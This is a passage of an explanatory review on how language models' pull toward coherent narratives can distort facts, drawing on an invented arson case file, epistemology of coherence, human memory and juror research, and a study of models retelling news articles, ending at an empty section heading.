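# Narrative coherence and factual distortion in language models

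## What coherence is and when it conflicts with accuracy

Language models write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use them to summarise documents, answer questions from search results and write up interviews. The sources often contradict each other, mention different people with the same name, or attach reservations to their findings. The output usually reads smoothly, but some of the smoothing changes the facts. Researchers mostly call such errors hallucination, a broad term for output that its source or the world does not support. Some prefer confabulation, a psychiatric term for the false accounts that some patients give in good faith. A narrower question is whether models' tendency to produce connected accounts causes errors that make an account more coherent than its evidence.

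### An invented case file

Suppose that a fire damages a furniture warehouse on the night of 3 March, and that the file on it holds five items.

- A guard at the site next door told police that a white van left the yard at about 9.40 pm, shortly before he noticed smoke.
- A woman who lives opposite told police that she had watched the yard all evening and that no vehicle left it.
- The warehouse dismissed Martin Keller, a forklift driver aged 34, in February.
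- A hire firm in the town rented a white van to Martin Keller, aged 52, on 2 March.
- The laboratory reported that residue on a floor sample may be petrol, and that the sample was too small to confirm it.

Asked for a short account of the fire, a model might write this:

> Martin Keller, a forklift driver, lost his job at the warehouse in February. On 2 March he hired a white van, and the next night a guard saw it leave the yard minutes before smoke appeared. Tests found petrol on the floor. Keller had set the fire in revenge for his dismissal.

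The ages in the file belong to two men, but the paragraph describes only one. This is entity conflation, which means presenting facts about two or more people or things as facts about one. The paragraph also omits the neighbour, so a conflict between witnesses that the file leaves open appears settled. It changes "may be petrol" to "found petrol", which is a certainty distortion, a change in how sure a claim sounds when someone rewrites it. Finally, it contains two unsupported links, which are relations between facts that the evidence does not establish. It treats the hired van as the van in the yard, and it presents the dismissal as the motive for a crime that nobody in the file alleges.

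All of these changes make the story more coherent. A careless writer could just as easily have introduced errors that made it less coherent, such as splitting one man into two or turning a firm laboratory finding into a doubtful one.

### Coherence, faithfulness and factuality

Narrative coherence is how well the parts of an account fit together as one story, whether or not it is true. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory of the communication scholar Walter Fisher, who used the term for the internal consistency that lets a story make sense in its own context. Fisher paired it with "narrative fidelity", which is how well a story matches what its audience already believes about the world. Fidelity in this sense does not test whether a story is accurate. The paragraph about Keller has high fidelity because a sacked worker burning down his old workplace is a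 familiar plot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out several of the criteria that Laurence BonJour proposed for the coherence of a set of beliefs. By these criteria, coherence rises with the number and strength of the inferential connections between the beliefs, and falls when they divide into unconnected groups or include unexplained anomalies. The tidy paragraph is more coherent in each of these ways. The merged Keller connects the dismissal to the van, the motive connects both to the fire, and the neighbour's awkward statement is gone.

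Adding an explanation can also make the whole account less likely to be true, as Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994. Take an example from the same encyclopedia entry. One source reports that Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety cannot fly. The two statements sit badly together until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. Yet three statements can never be jointly more probable than two of them alone:

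P(bird, cannot fly, penguin) ≤ P(bird, cannot fly)

Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied that this comparison leaves out the evidence. If a third source reported that Tweety is a penguin, three reports support the larger set and two support the smaller one, so the larger set can be more probable. Their reply applies only to explanations that somebody reported. No source reported Keller's revenge, so adding it to the paragraph makes the account claim more on the same evidence, and the account's probability can only stay the same or fall.

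Coherence is still a fair sign of truth in many ordinary cases, such as when several separate witnesses agree. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and also Olsson, later proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of statements is the more probable, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. Using computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that the more coherent set is usually the more probable under almost all the established measures. But coherence is a poor reason to trust a model's paragraph, because a single process wrote each sentence to fit the ones before it.

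A text is faithful if it agrees with the source it reports, and factual if it agrees with the world. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a news item that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album "1989" as "1988". A summary that repeats the error is faithful but not factual, and silently correcting it would make the summary factual but unfaithful. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, makes a similar distinction, noting that a model can agree with everything in its training data and still be wrong because the data are out of date.

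The same distinctions between coherence, faithfulness and truth apply to the warehouse file. Copying out its five items as a list would produce a faithful text with little narrative coherence. If the personnel office had entered the wrong month and Keller really lost his job in January, a faithful account would repeat the mistake. If the younger Keller later confessed, the last sentence of the tidy paragraph would turn out to be true, but it would still be unfaithful because the file contained no evidence for it. Coherence and faithfulness do not always conflict. A connected account could leave the gaps in the file open by saying that investigators do not know whether a vehicle left the yard, because two witnesses disagree, and that a hire record gives a former employee's name but a different age.

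A checker also has to decide what to do when sources disagree. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) requires every evaluation to specify a reference that determines what is true, the part of it available to the model, and a rule for resolving conflicts. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the text a hallucination. The warehouse file has no rule for choosing between the guard's account and the neighbour's, so a faithful summary has to include both. The framework would mark "Keller set the fire" as unknown, so its definition, taken strictly, would not count the boldest sentence in the paragraph as a hallucination.

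### How models learn and how researchers check them

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they chose. One method uses a reward model, which scores answers by predicting which one a judge would prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model.

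Researchers often check a model's text by splitting it into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and comparing each claim with the source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues point out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and a checker that treats them as the same will miss a dropped "may". Even careful splitting can miss entity conflation. The file supports both "Martin Keller lost his job in February" and "Martin Keller hired a white van on 2 March", but the word "he" wrongly linked the two claims to the same man. This method also misses the omitted neighbour, because an omission leaves no claim to compare with the source.

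Large studies produce too many claims for people to read, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, compared their judge with a human annotator on 400 claims about users, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether the evidence justified a claim. Judges do worse when the distortion is subtle. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had models retell news articles as stories. Excluding a group on neutral topics, 562 stories contradicted nothing in their source. Model judges still flagged 34% of these for distorting who did what to whom, or why, but two judges agreed on only 27 stories.

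Language models also differ in how much higher they rate coherent stories than incoherent ones. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave coherent stories an average rating of 6.24 and incoherent ones 6.01. A version with 70 billion parameters gave them average ratings of 6.43 and 4.68.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims, none of which follows from the others: that false outputs tend to be coherent, that the demand for a coherent account causes errors, and that training rewards those errors.

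Comparing true and false outputs can test whether the false ones tend to be more coherent. Sui and colleagues did this with three collections of dialogue, using a classifier that scores how story-like a text is from 0 to 1. False replies scored higher in all three: 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval. However, people wrote the FaithDial replies, and the gap is smallest in HaluEval, the only collection whose false replies all came from a language model. Being story-like also differs from being coherent. The two were correlated in these data, but so weakly (a pseudo-R² of 0.004) that one barely predicts the other. Even a strong correlation could be explained by the fact that models write nearly everything fluently, including their mistakes.

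Testing whether the demand for coherence *causes* errors requires experiments that change the demand and leave the evidence alone. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) switched off features inside the models that become more active on story-like text. The writing of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, became much less story-like. Its score for the presence of active characters fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, against 0.36 when the researchers switched off random features. If storytelling produced the errors, accuracy should have improved. Relative to the random condition, it rose by between 2 and 3 percentage points on a test of common misconceptions, fell slightly on FaithDial and barely moved on BEGIN. The models were small and old, and they scored ready-made answers, whereas a better test would have had them write from a source. The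 result therefore leaves the causal claim open, though it does show that the correlation alone is weak evidence for it.

Sun and colleagues instead varied the request, giving 12 models three facts about a person and six tasks. When the task was to choose a birthday gift, 27.0% of the models' claims went beyond the evidence, compared with 57.8% when it was to describe the person's home. When the same models were asked to list what they could infer from the facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The request evidently matters a great deal. But the models had no description of the home, so they had to invent details, whether or not those details were connected.

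To test the claim about training, we would need to know whether the training signal scores a tidy, unfaithful account higher than an untidy, faithful one, and whether training on that signal makes the errors more frequent. Much of the writing on this is argument rather than measurement. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that models learn to produce coherent sequences and that nothing in their objective requires them to track truth. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) similarly predicts that a system built for plausibility will produce coherent explanations that lack grounding. These arguments seem too quick. Much of the text that models learn from is true, so training them to predict it well also rewards a good deal of accuracy. We would have to measure which the training favors when a tidy falsehood competes with an untidy truth. *BiasScope* (2026), a study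 of model judges, offers a hint about preference training. It describes a tendency to prefer more detailed explanations even when the detail adds little accuracy. A judge with that tendency might well choose the account that gives Keller a motive.

### A test for coherence-driven errors

An error is coherence-driven if it makes an account more connected or settled than the evidence supports, and if it becomes more common when the request calls for a more connected account. Researchers can test both conditions by giving a model the same source with requests that call for more or less connected accounts.

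For the warehouse file, an experimenter could ask a model to list the statements, then to summarise them, then to explain in one continuous story what happened and why. If the model merges the two Kellers more often at each step, the merging passes the test. The experimenter would also want files in which the two records belong to one man, because a model that splits him in two as often as it merges the Kellers is merely careless. A single published incident can meet at most the first condition, because nobody knows what the model would have written in response to a different request.

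An experiment by Park and colleagues shows why both conditions matter. They had the same model rewrite the same article as a summary and as a story, which is close to the design the test needs. The stories omitted the person responsible for a harmful act, or reduced a stated cause to a sequence of events, six to seven times as often as the summaries did. But weakening a cause makes an account less connected, so that error fails the first condition. The story prompt also assigned a narrator and asked for about 200 words, and either could have caused some of the errors.

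Four rival explanations could account for the same wrong sentence about Keller. The simplest is poor retrieval, where the search step never delivered the hire record with the second age, so the model had no way to tell the two men apart. Putting the whole file in the prompt rules this out. Weak reading, where the model had the record but failed to register the difference, is harder to rule out. Direct questions help, because if a model answers "two" when asked how many Martin Kellers the file mentions, and then writes about one, it has not simply misread the file.

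A model can fill a gap in an account using prior beliefs, meaning what it learned in training about how things usually go, even if it doesn't favour a coherent story. Sun and colleagues found that unsupported claims were more common for people who fitted a stereotype (44.8%) than for people who defied one (37.0%). Invented names and unlikely plots reduce the influence of these beliefs, but a plot about a dismissed worker with a grudge would still be likely with invented names.

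Genre convention is the explanation for factual distortion most easily confused with coherence. Letters of recommendation praise specific achievements, and when models had to write one from three casual facts, 40.4% of the claims were entirely invented. A list of invented achievements need not form a connected story. Length also matters, because a longer text has room for more claims and more links between them. The cleanest comparison therefore uses texts of the same genre and length, such as one-page incident reports, and changes only whether the report must reach a single explanation or may leave the question open.

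## How people change stories to make them fit

In the 1970s, the American educational psychologist Rand Spiro ran experiments on what happens to a remembered story when the reader later learns something that does not fit it. Of the psychology experiments that changed the conditions under which people retell a story, his are the closest to this report's question.

### The engaged couple

Spiro's participants read about a man and a woman who met at college and planned to marry. The man did not want children and was slow to say so. In one version the woman did not want children either, because she had always wanted a career. In the other she was distraught, because she had always wanted a large family. Afterwards the experimenter remarked to each participant, as if in passing, either that the couple had married or that they had not, so that only some participants heard the ending the story had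 led them to expect.

Spiro also varied what people expected. Half knew that he would test their memory, and the rest thought he would ask them to evaluate the story. They all came back after two days, three weeks or six weeks, wrote the story down, and then rated how sure they were that each of their sentences matched something in the original.

According to the summary in *Passage Recall* (Hertel, Cosden and Johnson, 1980), most people remembered the story accurately. The exceptions were people who expected no memory test, heard a remark that contradicted the story and waited at least three weeks. Their errors reconciled the story with the remark. Those who read about the quarrel and then heard about a marriage remembered more harmony than the story contained, while those who read about agreement and then heard about a separation remembered conflict. They were also more confident in these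 errors than in what they remembered correctly. In the three-week group, people who trusted their errors more outnumbered the others five to one.

Spiro argued that the warning about the test prevented this because a memory test gives people a reason to keep the story separate from everything else they hear. The experimenter told the other group that the story was true and that he knew the couple, so a remark about their marriage was more news about the same two people. Readers could sensibly use it to update their picture of the relationship. Weeks later, they could no longer tell which parts of that picture came from the story and which they had inferred from the remark.

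Hertel and her colleagues thought the errors might instead have arisen during the writing. Spiro had asked people to write out a whole story, and somebody who has half forgotten a story must join the remaining pieces somehow. To reduce that pressure, Hertel's team gave 70 students a version of the same story and the same misleading instructions, but tested them with ten separate questions, such as how the story ended. The students rated their confidence straight after each answer.

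The table compares the average errors in the two experiments. Zero means accurate recall, positive scores mean people remembered too much harmony, and negative scores mean they remembered too much conflict.

| Ending of the story | Later remark | Written story, 2 days | Written story, 3 weeks | Separate questions, 2 days | Separate questions, 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Married | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
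| Agreement | Separated | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Quarrel | Separated | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Quarrel | Married | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

After three weeks, contradictory remarks shifted memory in the same direction in both experiments, but less strongly when people answered separate questions, as we would expect if having to produce a connected story caused part of the error. This evidence is weak because the two teams scored the answers differently, and remarks that fitted the story had a larger effect with questions than without them. Confidence changed more clearly, with Hertel's students surer of their correct answers than of their errors after three weeks, by slightly more than one point on a nine-point scale. Spiro had thought that the memory itself changed during the delay, but the follow-up suggests that at least some of the change happens when people try to recall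 the story.

A long delay is not always necessary. In *Superficial Processing of Explicit Inferences in Text* (Spiro and Esposito, 1977), students read short sketches of old classmates. In one, a karate champion hit a block, which broke. Some students then learned that he had quarrelled with his wife beforehand and performed badly when he could not concentrate. When questioned after all the sketches, these students were more likely to report that the story had not mentioned whether the block broke, or that the block had not broken. Students who read about the quarrel first made fewer such errors.

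Those who remembered the opposite of what they had read were about as confident as those who were right, with average ratings of 5.06 and 5.37 on a six-point scale. On unrelated questions, people were noticeably less sure of their wrong answers. In a second experiment with 24 students, Spiro and Esposito questioned some of them immediately after each sketch, and the order of the information then made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that readers correct the story as soon as they learn about the quarrel. Spiro and Esposito concluded that readers barely store a predictable fact because they can usually work it out again, so they get it wrong if a later fact makes a different outcome seem likely.

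### "The War of the Ghosts"

In 1932 the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported the best-known experiments on how people alter stories. English students tried to remember "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale whose events seemed disjointed to them. According to *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* (Alaoui-Soce and Tamir, 2026), the students reordered events, left out parts that did not match their expectations and added causes they felt were missing. Bartlett explained these changes by schemas, the general expectations people build up from experience.

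In *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024) played the tale twice to 114 Harvard students and asked them to recall it 12 hours later. Some students slept in between and others stayed awake. Half of each group also wrote the story down once shortly after hearing it. The researchers divided the tale into 42 statements and sorted the students' changes by type. Writing that one of the young men got into the canoe was an inference, because he travels with the warriors but the tale never mentions him getting in. Replacing a seal hunt with a fishing trip made the tale more conventional, and giving the warriors guns added something new.

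Of these changes, only the canoe clearly makes the tale more connected. The fishing trip makes it more familiar, but people might do that with any strange material, whether or not they were trying to tell a coherent story. Bartlett's experiments are therefore less direct evidence than Spiro's that people get facts wrong to make a story coherent. In Spiro's experiments, the conflict or harmony that people added had to fit a particular outcome.

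Among students who had not practised by writing the story down early, those who slept recalled an average of 1.58 more accurate statements and made 1.39 more inferences than those who stayed awake. Among students who stayed awake, those who had practised recalled 1.32 more accurate statements and made 1.33 more inferences than those who had not. People who remember a story well may therefore add more to it. Some of the difference after sleep may be because the students who slept wrote more, about 29 statements on average compared with about 26 for the others. Every group recalled few accurate statements, but Denis and colleagues counted a statement as accurate only if it was almost word for word, which excluded good paraphrases.

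People change a story less when it is already coherent. Alaoui-Soce and Tamir asked people to retell stories on five consecutive days and compared a tale structured like "Cinderella" with a scrambled version of it. Retellings of both versions became more stable over the five days, but those of the orderly version changed less from one day to the next and were more alike across people.

### Seeing a kick that was not there

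Experiments with video show that people can fill a gap within seconds, whereas the experiments on stories gave them time to forget. Brent Strickland and Frank Keil showed people short films of events such as someone running up to a ball and kicking it, and removed the moment of contact from half of the films. Viewers were more likely to say they had seen the kick if the next shot showed the ball in flight than if it showed something unrelated, such as a person jogging.

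Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, repeated this with footage of a professional football match and told viewers exactly what might be missing. In half of the clips, they cut the 160 milliseconds that showed the player's contact with the ball. Viewers who then saw the ball flying still reported more contacts that the clip had not shown than viewers who then saw something else, such as players preparing for a free kick. They did so even when they had to press a key as soon as they saw the contact. When they answered at the end of the clip instead, they were no less confident about these false reports than the general pattern of their ratings would predict.

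Viewers may report seeing the missing kick for one of two reasons. They may predict it from the player's run-up and mistake the prediction for something they saw, or they may infer it afterwards from the flying ball, just as someone who reads that Mary poured water on a bonfire and that the fire went out concludes that the water extinguished it. To separate the two explanations, Papenmeier and his colleagues replaced the second part of some clips with a white screen. If viewers were mistaking a prediction for something they saw, the run-up alone should still have led them to report a kick, but false reports rose only when they saw the result of the kick. In a further experiment, the researchers mixed clips with related and unrelated continuations and found that the effect did not depend on expectations built up over many clips of the same kind.

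The white-screen test assumes that a prediction survives when the picture disappears. Papenmeier and colleagues cite evidence that it can, since people who watch a moving object vanish tend to remember it as further along its path than it was. But they acknowledge that on some theories, people become aware of a prediction only when the next thing they see confirms it, which a white screen can't do. The results favour backward inference, but they rule out only predictions that don't need confirmation.

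People can also invent an ending when a story stops early. Raykov, Varga and Bird (2023), in *False Memories for Ending of Events*, stopped video clips just before an action finished and usually tested people a week later. One clip stopped after a boy jumped onto ice, and a participant remembered the ice breaking and the boy falling into the water. When a clip ran on into a new scene, people tended to forget the extra part, so their version also ended at a natural point. These effects were weaker when people were tested soon after watching.

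Raykov and colleagues found the invented endings only when people had to describe the clips, not in a recognition test. Having to produce an account evidently mattered, but a recognition test also gives people more reminders of what they saw, which may be enough to bring back the true ending.

### How jurors build a case

Jurors have to connect evidence that they hear in pieces, from witnesses who disagree. In the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model to explain how jurors do this. In this model, jurors first arrange the evidence into a story, using what they know about similar events to supply motives and causes. They then learn what the possible verdicts mean in law and choose the one that best matches their story. Their confidence depends on how much of the evidence the story covers, how coherent it is, and whether another story would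 explain the evidence equally well.

Pennington and Hastie gave participants the same evidence from a murder case in different orders. They presented each side's evidence either in the order of the events or in the order in which witnesses had testified. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of the events, 78% of participants chose a guilty verdict, compared with 31% when only the defence's evidence did. Since only the order changed, the difference in verdicts came from how easily participants could make a story out of the evidence.

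The story can also change how strong the evidence seems. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people for their opinions on several general questions, then gave them a libel case in which the same questions were in dispute. At first, a person's answers to the different questions were only weakly related. By the time people reached a verdict, their answers had shifted so that most of them supported it, whichever side they had chosen. The shift began before they committed to a decision. Simon calls this coherence-based reasoning, in which people's judgments of the evidence and their emerging verdict influence each other.

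This would mean that a reader of the warehouse file who suspects Keller would find the guard more reliable, the neighbour less reliable, and the trace of petrol more definite. Even without forgetting or inventing anything, the reader would shift each judgement slightly towards the same conclusion, and the case would look more settled than it is.

### How accurate ordinary recall is, and when errors help

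Most of Spiro's conditions produced essentially accurate recall, so his results don't show that people usually remember stories wrongly. Joseph Alba and Lynn Hasher reviewed research on schemas in 1983 and concluded that memory keeps far more detail than schema theories allow.

People sometimes remember a fact better when it does not fit the story. In *Metamemory for narrative text*, Maki and Swett (1987) gave 64 students two stories, each with one critical fact that was either consistent or inconsistent with the rest. In one, a woman looking for work in journalism had done either best or worst in her college writing courses, and students remembered the inconsistent version better. In the other, modelled on Spiro's story about a couple, they remembered both versions about equally well. These results do not contradict Spiro's, because the students knew that a memory test was coming and took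 it after ten minutes or a week. They do show how much his errors depended on the task and the delay. Maki and Swett also list earlier experiments in which people remembered interruptions to a routine, such as a restaurant visit, better than the expected steps.

Some psychologists and philosophers think memory errors are a sign of a memory system working well. *Defending the narrative self* (Schechtman, 2026) sets out the case. Patients who have trouble remembering past episodes often have trouble imagining future ones, and brain scans show that the two activities use overlapping regions. This suggests that people construct memories and imagined futures from the same materials. Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis argue that many changes to a memory come from interpreting it and updating it for present needs. Felipe De Brigard adds that a memory condensed from several similar experiences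 is often more useful than an exact record of one.

The argument is persuasive for someone deciding how to act. A friend of Spiro's couple would be right to revise an old impression of their quarrel after learning that they had been happily married for years. But the argument doesn't support someone whose job is to report what the original story contained, and Schechtman accepts that even small errors can be harmful in court testimony. She also quotes the philosopher Peter Goldie, a critic of narrative accounts of the self, who thought that telling our past as a story makes our old thoughts and feelings seem more definite than they were. A summary of conflicting documents has the same weakness if its writer treats a useful interpretation as part of the record.

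### A language model that misremembers Bartlett's story

Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, used a language model to simulate how such distortions might arise in the brain. In their theory, the hippocampus stores a compressed trace of an experience and the neocortex rebuilds the experience from it. Replaying the rebuilt version repeatedly then trains the neocortex until it can produce the memory without the trace. In the simulation, Mistral 7B, a small open language model, represented the neocortex.

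Spens and Burgess compressed the whole text of "The War of the Ghosts" into a single vector, a list of numbers that took up the space of one token (a word or piece of a word) in the input of the language model Mistral. Mistral reconstructed the story from this vector with some distortion. They then trained Mistral on its own reconstruction, gave it the opening words of the tale and let it continue. They compared numerical representations of each version's meaning with that of the original, and the version written after training had drifted further. They call the result an "approximation of an approximation" and compare it with Bergman and Roediger's 1999 repetition of Bartlett's study, in which the proportion of recalled statements with major distortions grew as the delay before recall increased.

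In the full theory, memory stores the most surprising phrases of a story alongside its compressed version. Spens and Burgess left those phrases out of this simulation, which made the results easier to interpret but probably increased the distortion.

To find out where the additions came from, they trained separate copies of Mistral on Wikipedia articles about one of five subjects, and then on the original tale. In the version from the copy trained on sport, the men played football. In the health version, a doctor bandaged the wounded man, and in the politics version, the men were acquitted of a charge. Prior knowledge shaped what the model added. But a football match does not make a story about a war party more coherent, so these additions are more like the fishing trip than like Spiro's reconciling errors.

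A simulation based on the video clips with missing endings comes closer. The researchers edited short stories so that some stopped too early and others ran past their natural end, while keeping both kinds the same length. Mistral more often added an ending to the stories that stopped early and more often dropped material from those that ran on. One story stopped while a guitarist was auditioning for a band. In Mistral's version, the band accepted him and he eventually became an excellent player.

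### Where the comparison with models fails

Spens and Burgess note that the usual method of training neural networks is biologically implausible, and that Mistral forgot old stories faster than people would as it learned new ones. They do not argue that language models mirror the brain. For the errors in model-written summaries, the more important difference is where the information is. Mistral distorted the tale when it no longer had the text, only a compressed trace or the effects of training. A model summarising the warehouse file has every word of it in its context, the text it can draw on while writing. The model may still fail to use the second Martin Keller's age, but forgetting over a three-week delay cannot be the reason.

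In their simulations, Spens and Burgess compared several ways of storing short stories, from the compressed vector alone to the full text. Here too, keeping more of the original made recall more accurate, but it took more space. Most of the distortion came from saving space, and a model with the whole source in its context does not need to save space in this way.

The comparison with forgetting works better when the model no longer has access to the source. A model may answer from what it learned in training, without a document to consult. A system may condense a long conversation into notes and discard the original. In repeated paraphrasing, each new version may replace the one before. In all these cases, later text has to be based on an earlier reconstruction, as it was when Mistral learned from its own version of Bartlett's tale.

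When a model still has the source, the football viewers and the jurors are better comparisons than Spiro's readers, because forgetting does not explain what they did. But the viewers saw the run-up before they saw the ball fly, whereas a model usually has the whole file before it writes its first word. The outcome can therefore influence every sentence, including those about earlier events, which largely removes the distinction between predicting and inferring backwards.

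The design of the white-screen experiment would still be useful. An experimenter could remove only the fire from the warehouse file. If the model then stopped treating the hired van as the van in the yard, the fire's presence in the file would clearly have prompted the link, though saying that the model wanted to explain the fire would describe the cause poorly. If the model still linked the two vans, the similarity of the records would be enough to explain the error, as it might be when models infer links between separate posts.

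## Rewriting news reports as stories

A model that rewrites a news report has the whole report in its prompt, so forgetting cannot explain the facts it changes. In the experiment described earlier, Park and colleagues had models rewrite about 2,000 news articles as both summaries and stories, and the models changed many facts. The team released the texts in October 2026 as ReTold-2k. The stories made it unclear who was responsible for harm far more often than the summaries did. Several details fit badly with the explanation that coherence reduced accuracy, although stories are usually more connected than summaries.

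### One article, two versions

The articles appeared in English between 2014 and 2026. Park and colleagues sorted them into four groups of similar size, from neutral subjects such as trade and sport up to massacres and terrorist attacks. Three inexpensive commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) each summarised every article to a little over half its length. One of them also retold it as a story, which the researchers compared with the same model's summary.

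Each story had one of twelve narrators, including a perpetrator, a victim, a witness, a bereaved relative, a journalist and a neutral observer. The models were instructed to write about 200 words in the narrator's voice and emotional tone, keep events in order and not invent facts. They refused 74 of the 2,000 requests, and 72 of those refusals were Claude's. In the end, 1,923 articles had both versions.

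Models tend to be lenient towards their own writing, so the other two models judged each text. They compared it with the article, looked for six types of distortion and quoted the passages they objected to. For each distortion, they then decided whether the narrator's viewpoint warranted it. A victim narrating a story, for example, may leave out something they could not have known. Summaries have no narrator, so every distortion in a summary counted as unwarranted, which makes the comparison stricter on summaries than on stories.

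The table gives the share of texts with an unwarranted distortion of each type, averaged over the three judges.

| Type | What changes | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing Actor | A harmful act loses the person who did it | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Causal Fading | A stated cause becomes a mere sequence of events | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Role Reversal | Perpetrator and victim change places | 0.0% | 1.2% |
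| Claim Laundering | Something "police said" becomes plain fact | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Selective Omission | More of the content disappears than the length requires | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented Addition | Facts or evaluations appear that the article lacks | 41.7% | 54.6% |

Park and colleagues call the first three accountability distortions. Both judges found one in 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries, or roughly 120 stories and 8 summaries. At least one judge found one in about 34% of stories and 7% of summaries. By that looser standard, only one version of an article was distorted in 661 cases, and in 587 of these it was the story. The gap appeared at every level of severity, including the neutral subjects, where at least one judge found such a distortion in 23.5% of stories and 6.0% of summaries.

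The judges differed so much in strictness that the absolute percentages mean little, but each judge flagged accountability distortions at least 3.4 times as often in stories as in summaries. Two judges could also apply the same label for different reasons. Claude and GPT both recorded Causal Fading in a story about police who had disabled the Retadup malware. Claude's stated reason was that the story no longer explained how the malware led to ransom demands, while GPT's was that it no longer explained how the police removed the malware.

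### An assault without an assailant

One article reported the arrest of a man in Cagliari, Italy, who had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and then allegedly raped her. GPT-5.4 mini retold this in the voice of a neutral observer. In its version, the man invites the woman over to discuss their past relationship, and "as the conversation progressed, it escalated into an alleged sexual assault."

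The sentence is active, but the subject of its second clause is the conversation, and nobody in the sentence commits the assault. Both judges marked this as Vanishing Actor, and neither thought a neutral observer's viewpoint justified it.

A program that looks for passive verbs would rate the story as clearer than the article. Across the collection, 13.5% of the verbs in the articles were passive, compared with 11.4% in the summaries and 6.5% in the stories. Passives that name no agent fell from 11.6% of verbs in the articles to 5.9% in the stories.

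Research on human readers suggests that leaving out who did the killing affects judgments of responsibility more than using the passive voice does. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) gave 2,402 people in the United States a short report of a police killing, worded in one of four ways. Readers judged the officer about equally responsible whether the headline used the active voice or the passive ("was killed by a police officer"). When the report mentioned only an "officer-involved shooting" and didn't say who killed the man, the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible was 9 percentage points, or 13%, lower.

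The wording also affected how people retold the report. When Moreno-Medina and colleagues asked participants to retell it a few minutes later, 92% of those who had read the active version wrote that an officer had shot or killed the man. The share was 16 percentage points lower among those who had read that the man "died". A reader of the Cagliari story might similarly leave out the attacker when retelling it.

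Rewriting can also make responsibility clearer. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (2023) asked models to put more responsibility on the perpetrator while keeping the facts, for instance by turning "a fatal stabbing" into "someone stabbed another person to death". The ReTold-2k prompt asked for no change in either direction, but 67.4% of the accountability distortions that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction reduced the perpetrator's responsibility.

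The share is still about two thirds without the stories that perpetrators narrate, so excuses in the perpetrator's own voice do not explain it. Neutral observers were the most lenient narrators, with 35 distortions that reduced responsibility and 2 that increased it. Bereaved relatives were the only narrators who clearly leaned the other way, increasing it 44 times and reducing it 30 times. Investigators were almost evenly split, at 11 and 10.

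Some of the tilt towards perpetrators, however, comes from the choice of categories. Removing an attacker or weakening a cause will usually make the attacker look less responsible. The 67.4% excludes Invented Additions, which would include stories that add a cause or blame someone the article does not blame. The figure therefore shows the direction of only the distortions it counts, which is not enough to show that the models favour perpetrators.

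### Why claim-by-claim checking misses the change

Vanishing Actor and Causal Fading remove information, so a checker of atomic claims misses them, just as it missed the omitted neighbour in the warehouse file. In the Cagliari story, the man invited the woman to his home and there was an alleged assault, and neither claim conflicts with the article.

Park and colleagues checked the 1,445 stories on non-neutral subjects for contradictions with the source articles and found at least one in 883, despite the instruction not to invent facts. Of the other 562 stories, at least one judge found an accountability distortion in 34.0%, but both judges found one in only 4.8% (27).

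Among all the stories on the same subjects, the corresponding rates are about 37% by one judge's verdict and 7% by both. Discarding every story that contradicts its source would therefore hardly change the first rate and would cut the second by about a third, so the check misses most of the problem by either measure. But the conclusion that one in three apparently accurate stories misrepresents responsibility depends on accepting verdicts that the second judge usually rejected.

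*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports. The survey found no criterion that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into atomic claims. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) found that checkers which verify facts one at a time have difficulty detecting changed relations between true facts.

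Detectors also raise false alarms about stories. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) tested several detectors on stories that models wrote from scientific articles for different audiences. Such stories deliberately simplify and adapt their source, and detectors designed for summaries could not reliably distinguish these changes from factual errors. One simple method flagged any name that appeared in the story but not in the article, so it treated capitalised metaphors as invented entities. A stricter version would raise more false alarms and still not find the missing man in Cagliari.

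### Does coherence explain the difference?

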